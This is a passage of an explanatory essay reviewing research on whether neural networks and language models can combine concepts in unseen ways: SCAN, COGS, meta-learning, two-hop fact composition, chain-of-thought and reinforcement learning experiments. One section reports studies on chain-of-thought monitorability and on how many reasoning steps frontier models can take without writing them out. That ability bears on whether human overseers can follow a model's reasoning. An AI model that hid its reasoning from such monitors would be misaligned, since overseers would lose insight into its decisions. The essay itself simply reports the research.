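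*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proves a similar result for networks that process images. If a network represents an object as a sum of its concepts, it can generalise perfectly after seeing only a few combinations. In the paper's experiments, training on a greater variety of combinations moved networks towards such representations, but more data alone did not. DINO and CLIP, two pretrained vision models, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

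### SCAN and the trouble with "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, the best-known early test of whether networks make this saving. The network must translate a command such as "jump twice and walk" into the actions JUMP JUMP WALK. SCAN has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network, a type that reads a sentence one word at a time. Each network had 100,000 training trials, each consisting of one command and its correct actions.

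When the researchers picked the training commands at random, the networks did well on the rest. Trained on 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the new ones right. Another network got about 93% right after training on 4% of all the commands (about 840), 54% after training on 2%, and 5% after training on 1%. It had 100,000 trials each time, so it did worse because it saw fewer different commands, not because it had less practice.

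In a harder test, the networks saw "jump" only by itself during training, in about 10,000 of the trials, but saw the other verbs in all kinds of commands, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% right. Adding a few longer commands with "jump" to the training helped a lot.

| Different longer commands with "jump" in training | Accuracy on new commands with "jump" |
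|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 38.3% |
| 16 | 77.8% |
| 32 | 88.4% |

This looks like a clear failure of the middle version of the claim, that a learner which has the concepts needs no practice at combining them. The networks had learned which action "jump" refers to, and had practised "twice" with other verbs, but couldn't combine the two. A defender of the middle version could reply that the networks didn't really have the concept "jump". Lake and Baroni measured how similarly one network represented different commands, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look", but the closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had linked "jump" to an action without learning that it was a verb like the others.

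The results for "turn left" support this reply. This command also appeared only by itself in training, but the best network got 90.3% of the longer commands right. Turning left is also part of the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had training examples of how it fits into a sequence.

The networks also did poorly on commands that needed more actions than those in training. After training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best network got only 20.8% right on commands that needed between 24 and 48. Even when it was given the correct length of each answer, it got only 60.2% right.

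These results are out of date. The networks were small and of a type few developers still use for language, and researchers have since solved SCAN, partly by prompting language models to work through the commands step by step.

### COGS and CFQ

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tested networks on sentences closer to ordinary English. The networks had to translate each sentence into a logical formula showing who did what to whom. The test sentences combined familiar words or familiar sentence structures in new ways. The networks got 96–99% right on sentences like those in training, but only 16–35% on the new combinations.

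Part of this gap has since closed. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on COGS. It got about 94% right on the 18 kinds of test that mainly involve words in new roles. The other three kinds, which involve new and more complex sentence structures, have proved much harder.

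In CFQ, which Daniel Keysers and colleagues published in 2020, a network has to turn English questions into database queries. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites this work for the finding that seeing the same part in varied contexts matters more than the amount of data. That finding agrees with the SCAN results.

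For a while, making language models larger didn't seem to help much either. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Qiu and colleagues gave models of different sizes extra training on tasks of this kind. With this training, larger models did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Models that were only given examples in their prompt improved with size, but smaller models with the extra training still beat them.

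### Practice on 100,000 invented languages

Lake and Baroni suggested in 2018 that a network might learn general rules if it had to handle many different tasks with similar rules. In a 2023 paper, they tested this with the artificial language of coloured circles that adults had learned from a few examples. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality, where meta-learning means learning how to learn.

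A program invents a small language like the one the adults learned. The network gets up to 14 instructions with their correct answers, then up to ten new instructions to interpret. It is trained on the correct answers to these, then moves on to another language in which the same words mean something else. "Dax" might be red in one language and an instruction to repeat a colour in the next. Memorising what "dax" means in one language doesn't help with the next, so the network has to learn how to work out the meanings of words from the examples and how to combine them.

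Lake and Baroni trained the network, a transformer with only 1.4 million weights, 50 times on each of 100,000 such languages. They then froze its weights and tested it on the language that people had learned, which was not in the training set.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave each word exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
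| Share of errors with "kiki" that failed to reverse the order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from the best of ten training runs, with answers drawn at random according to the network's probabilities. When the network always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right.

The network's human-like errors are less impressive than its human-like accuracy. Lake and Baroni wanted a model of human behaviour, so in training they sometimes replaced the correct answer with a typical human mistake, at about the rate people make it. The network made these mistakes because it had learned to imitate them, which doesn't show that people acquired them in the same way.

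The method also nearly solved the "jump" test in SCAN. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the commands wrong, but the same kind of network got 0.22% wrong after training in which words kept swapping meanings with others of the same type. On the 18 word-based tests in COGS, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the network got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on the three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method doesn't automatically handle forms of generalisation that the network hasn't practised.

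One objection is that the network has only moved its practice to an earlier stage. It learns a new language from 14 examples without changing its weights, but only after 5 million episodes of learning other languages. Each episode had up to 24 answers to correct, so it may have had as many as 120 million corrections. Lake and Baroni don't dispute this. They write that the network's ability to combine what it knows comes from its training data, not its design, and suggest that children may also improve through practice.

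One of their comparisons comes close to the experiment nobody has run with children, in which one group practises combining and the other practises only the parts. They trained one version of the network on questions that always matched an example it had just seen, so it could copy the answer without combining anything. This version was very poor at predicting how people interpret new instructions, while a version that practised combining, and was trained only on correct answers, was far better. Since people's answers were mostly correct, the copying network had probably not learned to combine. This is good evidence that networks of this kind need to practise combining.

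However, the network doesn't have to practise with the same concepts it will later combine. Its training included no language with the test language's rules, yet it could still use those rules. So a modest form of the middle version is still possible, in which a learner that has practised combining some concepts needs no further practice to combine others.

Language models may get such practice without anyone planning it. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that the ability to combine new items from examples in the prompt also appears in language models trained on large amounts of text. One suggestion is that some passages can be predicted only by combining new concepts within the passage, so pretraining includes a great many small exercises like those Lake and Baroni designed. If so, the objection about earlier practice applies to these models too, though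 nobody knows how many exercises they had.

### More tasks and larger networks

A network may not need specially designed exercises if it sees enough different tasks. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained simple networks on tasks built from modules, each of which is a set of weights. A task mixes a few modules at various strengths to produce a small network, and the trained network has to reproduce what that small network does. With 16 modules, up to three in each task and six possible strengths, there are about 125,000 tasks.

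The learners did better on held-out tasks when they were larger and trained on more tasks. In one set of tests, their answers accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct answers. Describing a task with a list of modules, a sentence or a set of examples made little difference, though some descriptions required a larger network. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, and transformers needed fewer than the simple networks.

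Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can perform all the tasks to any chosen accuracy using a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising the tasks would take exponentially more neurons. The proof does not show that training will find such a solution.

The training tasks had to meet conditions much like those in the lamp example. The learners did badly if a module never appeared in training, or if the modules fell into two groups that never appeared together. Rare modules also caused trouble, but having a few very common ones did not. The tasks were also favourable because each one adds its modules' weights together before doing anything else. Many phrases don't work like this, since a word's contribution can depend on the word it's combined with, as "stone" does in "stone wall" and "stone lion".

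### Why seeing every part isn't enough

Chang and colleagues studied tasks in which the answer isn't a sum of separate contributions from each part. Their network receives three symbols, each from a set of 50. One table turns the first two symbols into an intermediate symbol, and a second table turns that symbol and the third input into the answer. The researchers filled both tables at random, so neither follows a general rule. The network sees only the three input symbols and the answer.

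The network can still generalise if it learns that two pairs of symbols are interchangeable. Suppose "A B" and "C D" give the same answers whenever the same third symbol follows them. Once the network has seen the answer to "A B E", it can give the same answer for "C D E". Chang and colleagues call this pattern matching, and call an example "covered" if a series of such swaps connects it to a training example.

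With 5,000 training examples, swaps based on a single shared context already covered every test example. But the network needed about 20,000, a third of the roughly 61,000 possible examples, before it got nearly all the rest right. With fewer, it first learned the test examples it had the most evidence for.

Some of this caution is reasonable, because a careful reasoner would also want more than one match unless it could find other evidence. About one pair in 50 is interchangeable with "A B", but an unrelated pair also gives the same answer in any one context about one time in 50. A single match is therefore right only about half the time, while two matches are right about 98% of the time.

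The number of training examples needed also grows with the number of symbols, somewhat faster than the number of table entries but more slowly than the number of combinations. If *n* is the number of symbols, the tables have on the order of *n*² entries, and there are on the order of *n*³ combinations. Chang and colleagues found that the number of examples needed grew as about *n*^2.26, within the range they had derived mathematically. Doubling the number of symbols therefore multiplies the table entries by 4, the examples needed by about 4.8, and the combinations by 8.

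This rate of growth was the same for networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights, and Mamba, a different type of network, also stayed within the predicted range. For learners that rely on pattern matching, the structure of the task seems to matter more than the size of the network.

The networks had much more trouble when the middle symbol affected the answer through both the first and second tables. They failed to master this task even with 50,000 examples. After 36,000 passes through the data, one network reached 96% accuracy, but it had learned separate versions of the same intermediate result for different middle symbols. A phrase such as "fake gun" may have a similar structure, since "gun" determines both which properties "fake" removes and which remain.

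### New combinations that are not really new

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt some of the successes. The researchers trained small transformers to apply a series of functions to a string of letters, such as putting the letters in order or keeping only the vowels. During training, the networks saw the names of the functions, the original string and the final result. They then had to apply the functions in series they had not practised.

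The networks often got 70–100% of the new series right, but many of these had the same effect as a series from training. For example, sorting a string and then picking its most common letter gives the same result as picking the letter first and then sorting that one letter. Accuracy fell almost to zero when no test series had the same effect as a training series, and rose to 70–80% when every test series did.

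In another version, each function replaced every letter with a different one according to its own random table. Different series of functions then almost never had the same effect. After seeing 100,000 training examples 100 to 200 times, the networks got no new series right, even those with only two functions. These networks never practised a function by itself, so they may not have learned the individual functions or how to combine them.

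Even so, the training data can contain enough information to work out the answer by reasoning. Suppose a learner knows the effects of "A then C", "B then C" and "B then D", and has to apply "A then D" to the letter *k*. If "A then C" turns *k* into *m*, the learner can look for the letter, say *t*, that "B then C" also turns into *m*. Because C never turns two different letters into the same one, A must turn *k* into the same letter that B turns *t* into. The answer is therefore whatever "B then D" turns *t* into. A reasoner could do this for a series it had never practised, while a network that answered directly failed after millions of corrections.

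SCAN also contains commands that are worded differently but require the same actions, such as "jump after walk" and "walk and jump". These equivalents may have helped the networks when they trained on a random 80% of the commands. They are less likely to explain the networks' 93% accuracy after training on only 4%, because most commands would then have had no equivalent in the training set.

The effect also appears in larger networks. Pruthi and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B, a pretrained language model, to predict the output of computer programs. For most functions, the model improved substantially only if its training included another program that did the same thing. The researchers caution that they couldn't control real programs as closely as their artificial tasks, so the improvement may have other causes.

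### Learning by analogy

People often combine concepts they have never seen together by using parts of them that they have. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who has never seen a peacock eating rice but has seen a chicken do it. Both birds pick up rice with their beaks in the same way, so the person can imagine the peacock eating by combining the chicken's pecking with the colourful tail they have seen on peacocks.

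Kong and colleagues turn this into a mathematical condition. They treat an image as the product of many small features, each of which depends on a few others. A new combination is possible if, for every feature, the features it depends on have already occurred together in at least one training example, which can be different for each feature. The condition is easier to meet when each feature depends on only a few others, because fewer features then need to have occurred together.

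This theory explains the triangular light bulb better than adding up parts does. A learner needs to have encountered sharp glass edges somewhere, but it doesn't need to have seen a triangular bulb or any other triangular glass object. The theory also suggests that deliberation could help. A network might not notice that a peacock and a chicken have the same kind of beak, whereas a reasoner could look for such similarities. But a reasoner that had never seen anything peck could not work out what a beak does to rice.

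The theory doesn't give the number of examples a learner needs. It also assumes that the features form a suitable hierarchy and that the learner can recover them from images and captions, which Kong and colleagues prove only under further conditions.

### Counting the practice

Counting each corrected answer as one learning episode makes these studies easier to compare. In each episode, the network gives an answer and the training procedure compares it with the right one. Seeing the same example 100 times therefore counts as 100 episodes. Lake and Baroni's 2023 paper instead uses "episode" for a whole invented language, which contains up to 24 corrected answers.

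| Task | Different training examples | Corrected answers | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN with 4% of commands, Lake and Baroni in 2018 | About 840 | 100,000 | About 93% |
| Two hidden tables, Chang and colleagues | About 20,000 | More than 2 million | Nearly 100% |
| Two or more random letter tables, Pruthi and colleagues | 100,000 | 10–20 million | 0% |
| Invented languages, Lake and Baroni in 2023 | Up to 2.4 million, in 100,000 languages | Up to 120 million | 82.4% |

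Redhardt and colleagues can't be added to the table because they count tasks, each of which supplies an endless stream of fresh examples.

Accuracy doesn't rise with the amount of practice across these tasks, because the tasks differ too much and the variety of the examples matters more than their number. The totals also depend on where the count starts. The network trained on invented languages needed 14 examples to learn the test language, counting only examples from that language, but up to 120 million corrected answers counting from random weights. The adults also needed only 14 examples to learn the language, and spent about 23 minutes on the experiment, but they too had a long history of combining words, which nobody has counted.

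## How much does step-by-step reasoning help with combinations never trained on?

The adults who learned the invented language of coloured circles could think before they answered, while the networks that failed with "jump" and with the random letter tables could not. A language model that writes out a chain of thought is more like the adults in this respect, so it is the nearest thing to a test of the middle version of the claim, that a learner which already has the concepts needs no practice at combining them. Researchers compare a model's answers on held-out combinations with and without written steps. The test is imperfect because most of these models were pretrained on a great deal of human reasoning.

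### One question, two facts

Suppose a model has learned from separate documents that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Someone then asks which city Russ's spouse was born in.

If the model can write out its reasoning before answering, it can begin with "The person Russ is married to", which it has already learned to complete with "Hay". It then only has to say where Hay was born, which it has also learned, so it can handle the new combination using two familiar steps. If the model must answer immediately, it has to find Hay's name without writing it and use it to look up the city, all in the computation that produces one word.

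In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 such sets of a person, a spouse and a city. They gave four language models, including GPT-4o, extra training on the facts, with each question and answer in 30 wordings. For 450 of the sets, the training also included the combined question, answered both with and without the written step. They then asked the models the combined question about the other 243 sets. All four models recalled the single facts. They did well on the new questions when they wrote the step, but no better than chance when they didn't.

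The models had therefore learned nothing they could use for new people from hundreds of examples of joining facts silently. They could join facts about new people in writing, but they had practised that on the 450 sets too, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have done it without practice.

The models did better without writing out their reasoning when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. They also had some success when one fact came from pretraining. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and was then asked when Scala was released. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of those from pretraining, but answered only about 20% of the combined questions correctly. It therefore combined the facts in fewer than a third of the cases where it could recall both.

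### Why silent joining fails

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below. To join two facts in a single pass, it has to look up the first fact in a lower layer than the second. Balesni and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they had stored the facts in the wrong order. If a model had spread the facts evenly over its layers, about half the pairs would have been in the right order by chance, and it should have got about half the questions right. The models did worse than that, and forcing a model to store the first facts in lower layers didn't help. The researchers suspect that training teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an answer, while the second lookup needs "Hay" as an input, and that these have different forms inside the network. Writing the name down avoids the problem because the model then reads it like any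 other word.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this explanation more directly. Models learned, for instance, that a person was now a citizen of Japan, and then had to name the head of state of that person's country. They could repeat almost all the new facts and already knew most of the heads of state, but after ordinary extra training Qwen2.5-7B got only 30% of the combined questions right. Shi then took the internal pattern the model forms when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence and inserted it where the question mentions the person's country. This raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%. A training method that aims for this pattern from the start raised accuracy on the original questions from 30% to 71%, compared with 54% when the model used facts from its own pretraining.

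Shi concludes that the models could reason but had stored the new facts badly. A defender of the middle version could likewise say that the networks that failed with "jump" could combine concepts but lacked a proper concept to combine. But then having a concept includes having it in a form the network can use with its other knowledge, and a network may not get that from learning a fact by itself.

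A seed AI may need practice with combinations before it can combine concepts in new ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts and some two-step combinations of them. It learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had already been the second step in a training combination. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance, however long the network trained. The researchers then ran the input through the same layers twice, so that the second pass could look up any fact the first could. This looped network handled both kinds of question.

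Looping isn't always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a standard and a looped transformer on questions whose intermediate name appeared in no two-step training example, and both answered almost none of them. They then designed looped networks that feed the intermediate name into the second pass in the same form as an input word, which is close to writing it down internally. Two of the three designs answered nearly every question when trained only on the final answer. When the networks had to predict every word, as language models do, their accuracy rose and then declined.

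### Larger models need the written step less

Ordinary pretraining can eventually give models some ability to combine facts without writing out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could give a person's year of birth. They got at least 99% right when one fact was enough, but most were close to guessing when they had to identify the person through someone else. Only the largest transformers, which had 8 billion weights and were trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% on these harder questions.

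Leading commercial models do much better. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves as pretraining makes a model better at predicting text. Some architectural changes also help. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the same ability by how long people need to answer questions that a model gets right half the time. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5's time horizon was about three minutes, and this measure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that GPT-6 Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The earlier study had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

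A question that takes people a long time doesn't necessarily have many steps. For an informal test posted on LessWrong in September 2026, Subramani therefore wrote questions that chain several facts together, and told the models to answer immediately. One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and some versions of the question identify the city more directly than others.

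| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can do four or five steps without writing them out and Sol two or three, and suspects that Astra's looped design is part of the reason. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 24 questions, but the questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

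Whether a model needs to write out steps to combine two or three familiar facts therefore depends on the model. This weakens the objection that reasoning can match human accuracy but not human speed. But the improvement came with better pretraining and new designs, and better pretraining may just mean that the model has learned more from practice.

### Showing a model how to split a command

How a model divided up a problem mattered a great deal in 2022. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 the SCAN commands that require longer action sequences than those in the training set. The model had no extra training, but its prompt contained eight examples of splitting a long command into shorter ones and 14 examples of turning commands into actions.

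*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) works through the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model splits it into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It translates "look right" as a right turn and a look. That answer goes into the prompt for "look around right", which repeats the pair four times. The new answer then goes into the prompt for "look around right thrice", which makes twelve pairs. Two walks bring the total to 26 actions, but each step adds only one thing to a result already in the prompt.

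With this method, GPT-3 got 99.7% of the commands right. It got 16.7% when it answered directly and 16.2% with ordinary chain of thought, where the prompt had the same 14 translation examples but not the eight on splitting. The method was just as accurate on the other SCAN tests, including the "jump" test. SCAN was already public, so it may have been in GPT-3's pretraining data. But if GPT-3 had memorised the answers, it should have done better when answering directly.

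Twenty-two examples replaced the more than 15,000 that specialised systems trained on. This fits the weak version of the claim, in which reasoning reduces the practice needed, if GPT-3's pretraining isn't counted. It is weaker evidence for a seed AI, because people had worked out the structure of the problem in advance. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translation examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, and eight examples of splitting were enough only because SCAN's grammar has just 20 rules. Ordinary chain of thought did no better than direct answers, so writing out steps helped little until people showed the model which steps to write.

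### Operations practised only alone

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) controlled more closely what their model had practised. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on five operations that change a row of Greek letters: reversing the row, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling every letter, removing repeats, and moving the first letter to the end.

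Suppose a model has to double each symbol in the row α γ, reverse the result, and then swap α with β and γ with δ. A model that writes its steps records α α γ γ, then γ γ α α, then δ δ β β, and after each step it lists the operations that remain. A model that answers directly has to produce δ δ β β at once.

The researchers gave each version of the model about 5,000 operations to practise on, either singly or in chains.

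| Training | 3 operations, written | 3 operations, direct | 9 operations, written | 9 operations, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 91.8% | 10.9% | 22.3% | 0.7% |
| Chains of three | 99.3% | 75.9% | 79.3% | 5.1% |
| Chains of three and five | 100% | 51.0% | 90.4% | 5.7% |

The results for the model trained on single operations come closest to confirming the middle version. Without practising any combination of these operations, the model got 91.8% of the three-operation tasks right when it wrote out its steps. It did badly on nine operations, where practice with chains helped a lot. Even a little of this practice helped with five operations. The model got 78% of those tasks right after training on about 170 chains of three, a tenth of the total, compared with 63% after training on 5,000 single operations.

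In another experiment, the model practised four of the operations both singly and in chains, but the fifth only singly. With written steps, it solved 66.7–87.1% of nine-operation tasks, depending on which operation the researchers kept out of the chains. On five-operation tasks, it solved 84.8–97.1% with written steps and 16.9–35.6% without. These figures slightly overstate how well the model combined the fifth operation with the others, because some test tasks probably didn't include it. If the tests used all five operations equally often, about 13% of the nine-operation tasks would have lacked it. Even if the model solved all of those, it would still have solved more than 60% of the rest for the operation with the lowest score.

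Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for silent reasoning. Their network couldn't use a fact as a second step if that fact had appeared only by itself in training. Writing out the first step seems to remove this obstacle because the second step then becomes the kind of task the model was trained on.

Qwen3-4B also had help from its pretraining and, in at least some of the tests, from a worked example in the prompt. Without that example, the accuracy of the model trained on chains of three fell from 88.9% to 82.5% on seven-operation tasks.

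### How errors add up

A model that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and never corrects one will get about 91% of nine-step chains right, but only 37% of hundred-step chains. More generally, Liang and colleagues prove that if the single steps are like those in training, the expected error on a new combination is at most the sum of the expected errors on its steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of each step but not on the number of steps. This holds even if the model has never trained on the whole combination. Until its first mistake, the model is in the same position as a perfect reasoner, so that mistake has to be an ordinary mistake on a single step.

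The sum can't be improved on in general, because the researchers construct a task in which one mistake spoils everything after it, and the error there grows in proportion to the number of steps as long as mistakes are rare. Part of the error comes from having too few training examples, and their bound on this part grows more slowly. For a fixed number of examples of each step, the bound only doubles when the chain becomes four times as long, because one network handles all the steps.

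The model trained on single operations did much worse over nine operations than its error rate over three would suggest. It got 91.8% right over three, which means about 97% per operation. At that rate it would have got 77% right over nine, but it got only 22%. A likely reason is that a long list of remaining operations looked unlike anything in its training, so even the single steps were unfamiliar. The theory allows for this by adding a penalty for each step that differs from the training examples.

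Small errors can also build up even when a model divides the problem perfectly. In another task from Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3 had to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" becomes "keg". With least-to-most prompting, accuracy fell from 94% for four words to 74% for twelve. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, it fell from 84.2% to 31.8%. The model nearly always identified the last letters correctly, but it sometimes dropped or doubled a letter when adding it to the earlier result. A model that checked its work could catch many of these errors, but the theory doesn't cover models that select or revise their chains of thought.

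### What written steps let a transformer compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces a word. Each word it writes gives it another pass through all its layers, in which it can use the results it has already written.

Balesni and colleagues summarise several proofs about this limit. Guhao Feng and others proved that a transformer can't solve some problems without a chain of thought. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that the problems it can solve without one all belong to a class called TC⁰, which is roughly the set of problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is. They also proved that a transformer can solve a larger class if it can write enough intermediate steps.

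Written steps also make problems easier to learn, though someone or something has to supply them. Liang and colleagues cite a proof that if the training data include the intermediate steps, even a linear predictor, which is far simpler than a transformer, can approximate any function a computer can compute.

It is unclear how much these limits matter in practice for models with more than a hundred layers. They probably matter little for ordinary phrases. Working out what "triangular light bulb" means takes only a handful of steps, so writing them out probably helps a model because the steps are familiar, not because it adds computing power.

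### When the parts change each other

Each written step has to preserve the information that later steps need. Liang and colleagues illustrate chain of thought with a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German, and can therefore translate English into German through French. If the sentence is "You are late", spoken to two friends, the correct French is "Vous êtes en retard", but "vous" is also the polite word for one person. A translator who sees only the French has to guess between the informal "ihr" and the polite "Sie", and may guess wrong even though the French is correct.

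The same thing can happen with rows of letters. When the researchers removed the input and the list of remaining operations from each written step, average accuracy on seven-operation tasks fell from 85% to 68%.

Combining concepts is also harder because a concept's effect can depend on what it is combined with, while the operations in these experiments do the same thing wherever they occur. "Twice" always repeats an action, and reversing a row works the same way whatever letters are in it. A model that had learned "stone" from walls and floors might write that a stone lion is an animal made of stone, and then base its later steps on that mistake. In the terms of the proof, applying "stone" to an animal is an unfamiliar step, so doing well on walls doesn't guarantee that the model will get it right.

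A model with enough information about animals and statues could still reach the right answer without having seen "stone animal" in training, but it would first have to detect that the obvious step fails. In SCAN, people showed the model how to divide the commands, and in the Greek-letter tasks the instructions listed the operations in order. "Triangular light bulb" has no such list, so a model has to find the steps as well as carry them out.

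## Was the ability to reason itself learned by practice?

Qwen3-4B could combine three operations when it wrote out its steps, even though it had practised them only one at a time. This ability came partly from earlier training on other material. The main objection to the evidence from reasoning models is that this earlier training was also a learning period. On this view, a model can skip practice on a particular combination only because it has already practised reasoning on an enormous number of other problems.

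### How developers train a reasoning model

Developers first pretrain a language model on text that includes a great deal of human reasoning, such as textbook solutions and arguments on internet forums. They then usually add supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions word by word. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scoring. An attempt gets 1 if its final answer exactly matches the known answer, or if its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to mark the attempts by hand, so developers can run as many as they can afford.

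A common training method compares several attempts at the same problem. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, which subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the words of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore only strengthen what the model already does occasionally.

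Even academic experiments on small models use many attempts. Yue and colleagues compared training methods using 1,024 attempts per batch (eight at each of 128 problems), and Chen and colleagues used 4,096. At 4,096 per batch, a thousand batches take about four million attempts. Companies almost certainly use far more for their leading products.

### Practice with functions that have meaningless names

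Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They used 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them uninformative names such as "func_16". One removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Each function is an atomic skill, a single operation that can form part of larger tasks.

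The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned the functions one at a time. It produced worked answers with the definitions in view, then trained on about 116,000 of its correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each function's name meant. The researchers then split the functions into two sets, used one for reinforcement learning, and tested the model on combinations of functions from the other. One pass through the 50,000 practice problems, at 16 attempts each, would take 800,000 attempts.

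After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model got about 90% of single functions right, but less than 25% of pairs and almost no chains of three. If it had applied each function in a pair with 90% accuracy and made no other mistakes, it would have got 81% of the pairs right, so knowing the functions was not enough to combine them reliably.

Reinforcement learning on pairs worked much better. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never practised chains that long, or any combination of the functions in the test. When the researchers instead repeatedly trained the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs, it never got more than 2.6% of the chains of three right.

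The mistakes also changed. Before the practice with pairs, the model's mistakes usually came from ignoring all but one of the functions or getting their combination wrong. Afterwards it never ignored a function, and most of its mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly.

These results seem to contradict those of Liang and colleagues, whose Qwen3-4B combined three operations without practising any combinations. But their instructions listed the operations in order, while Yuan and colleagues' Llama model had to work out from an expression such as func_2(func_16(x)) that func_16 comes first. Practice with combinations may mainly teach a model to find the steps. Llama had also probably seen a vast number of nested functions in pretraining, but 116,000 examples with only one function each may have taught it to stop looking for a second. Practice with combinations may also have reversed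 this.

The practice also helped with a different task. In Countdown, the model must reach a target by combining given numbers, for example 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basic skills of both tasks solved 17% of the three-number problems. With no reinforcement learning on Countdown itself, it solved 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions, and 35% when that training included pairs. A model with the same practice on strings but no basic training in Countdown failed completely.

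So what the model learned from combining string functions helped it combine numbers, as long as it already had the atomic skills. This is good evidence that practice at combining in one task can help in another, though 35% is far from mastery.

### Practice needs a starting point

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that reinforcement learning did not always teach a model to combine its skills. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic with 11 numbers replaced by symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They then linked three to five problems, so that each after the first needed the answer to an earlier one, and trained the model on these linked problems with reinforcement learning.

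The model improved substantially if its supervised examples had included pairs of linked problems, but not at all if they had included only separate problems, even though it had the skills for each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with the results from the string functions.

A likely explanation is that the two experiments started at different levels of difficulty. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model sometimes got right, so there were successes to reward. A model that always fails on chains of three to five gets no useful signal. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this mathematically. If a model takes a useful step in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the step raises the chance of success by Δ, reinforcement learning pushes the model towards that step with a strength proportional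 to *p*(1 − *p*)Δ. A step that occurs in 10% of attempts gets about 90 times as strong a push as an equally useful one that occurs in 0.1%, and a step that never occurs gets none.

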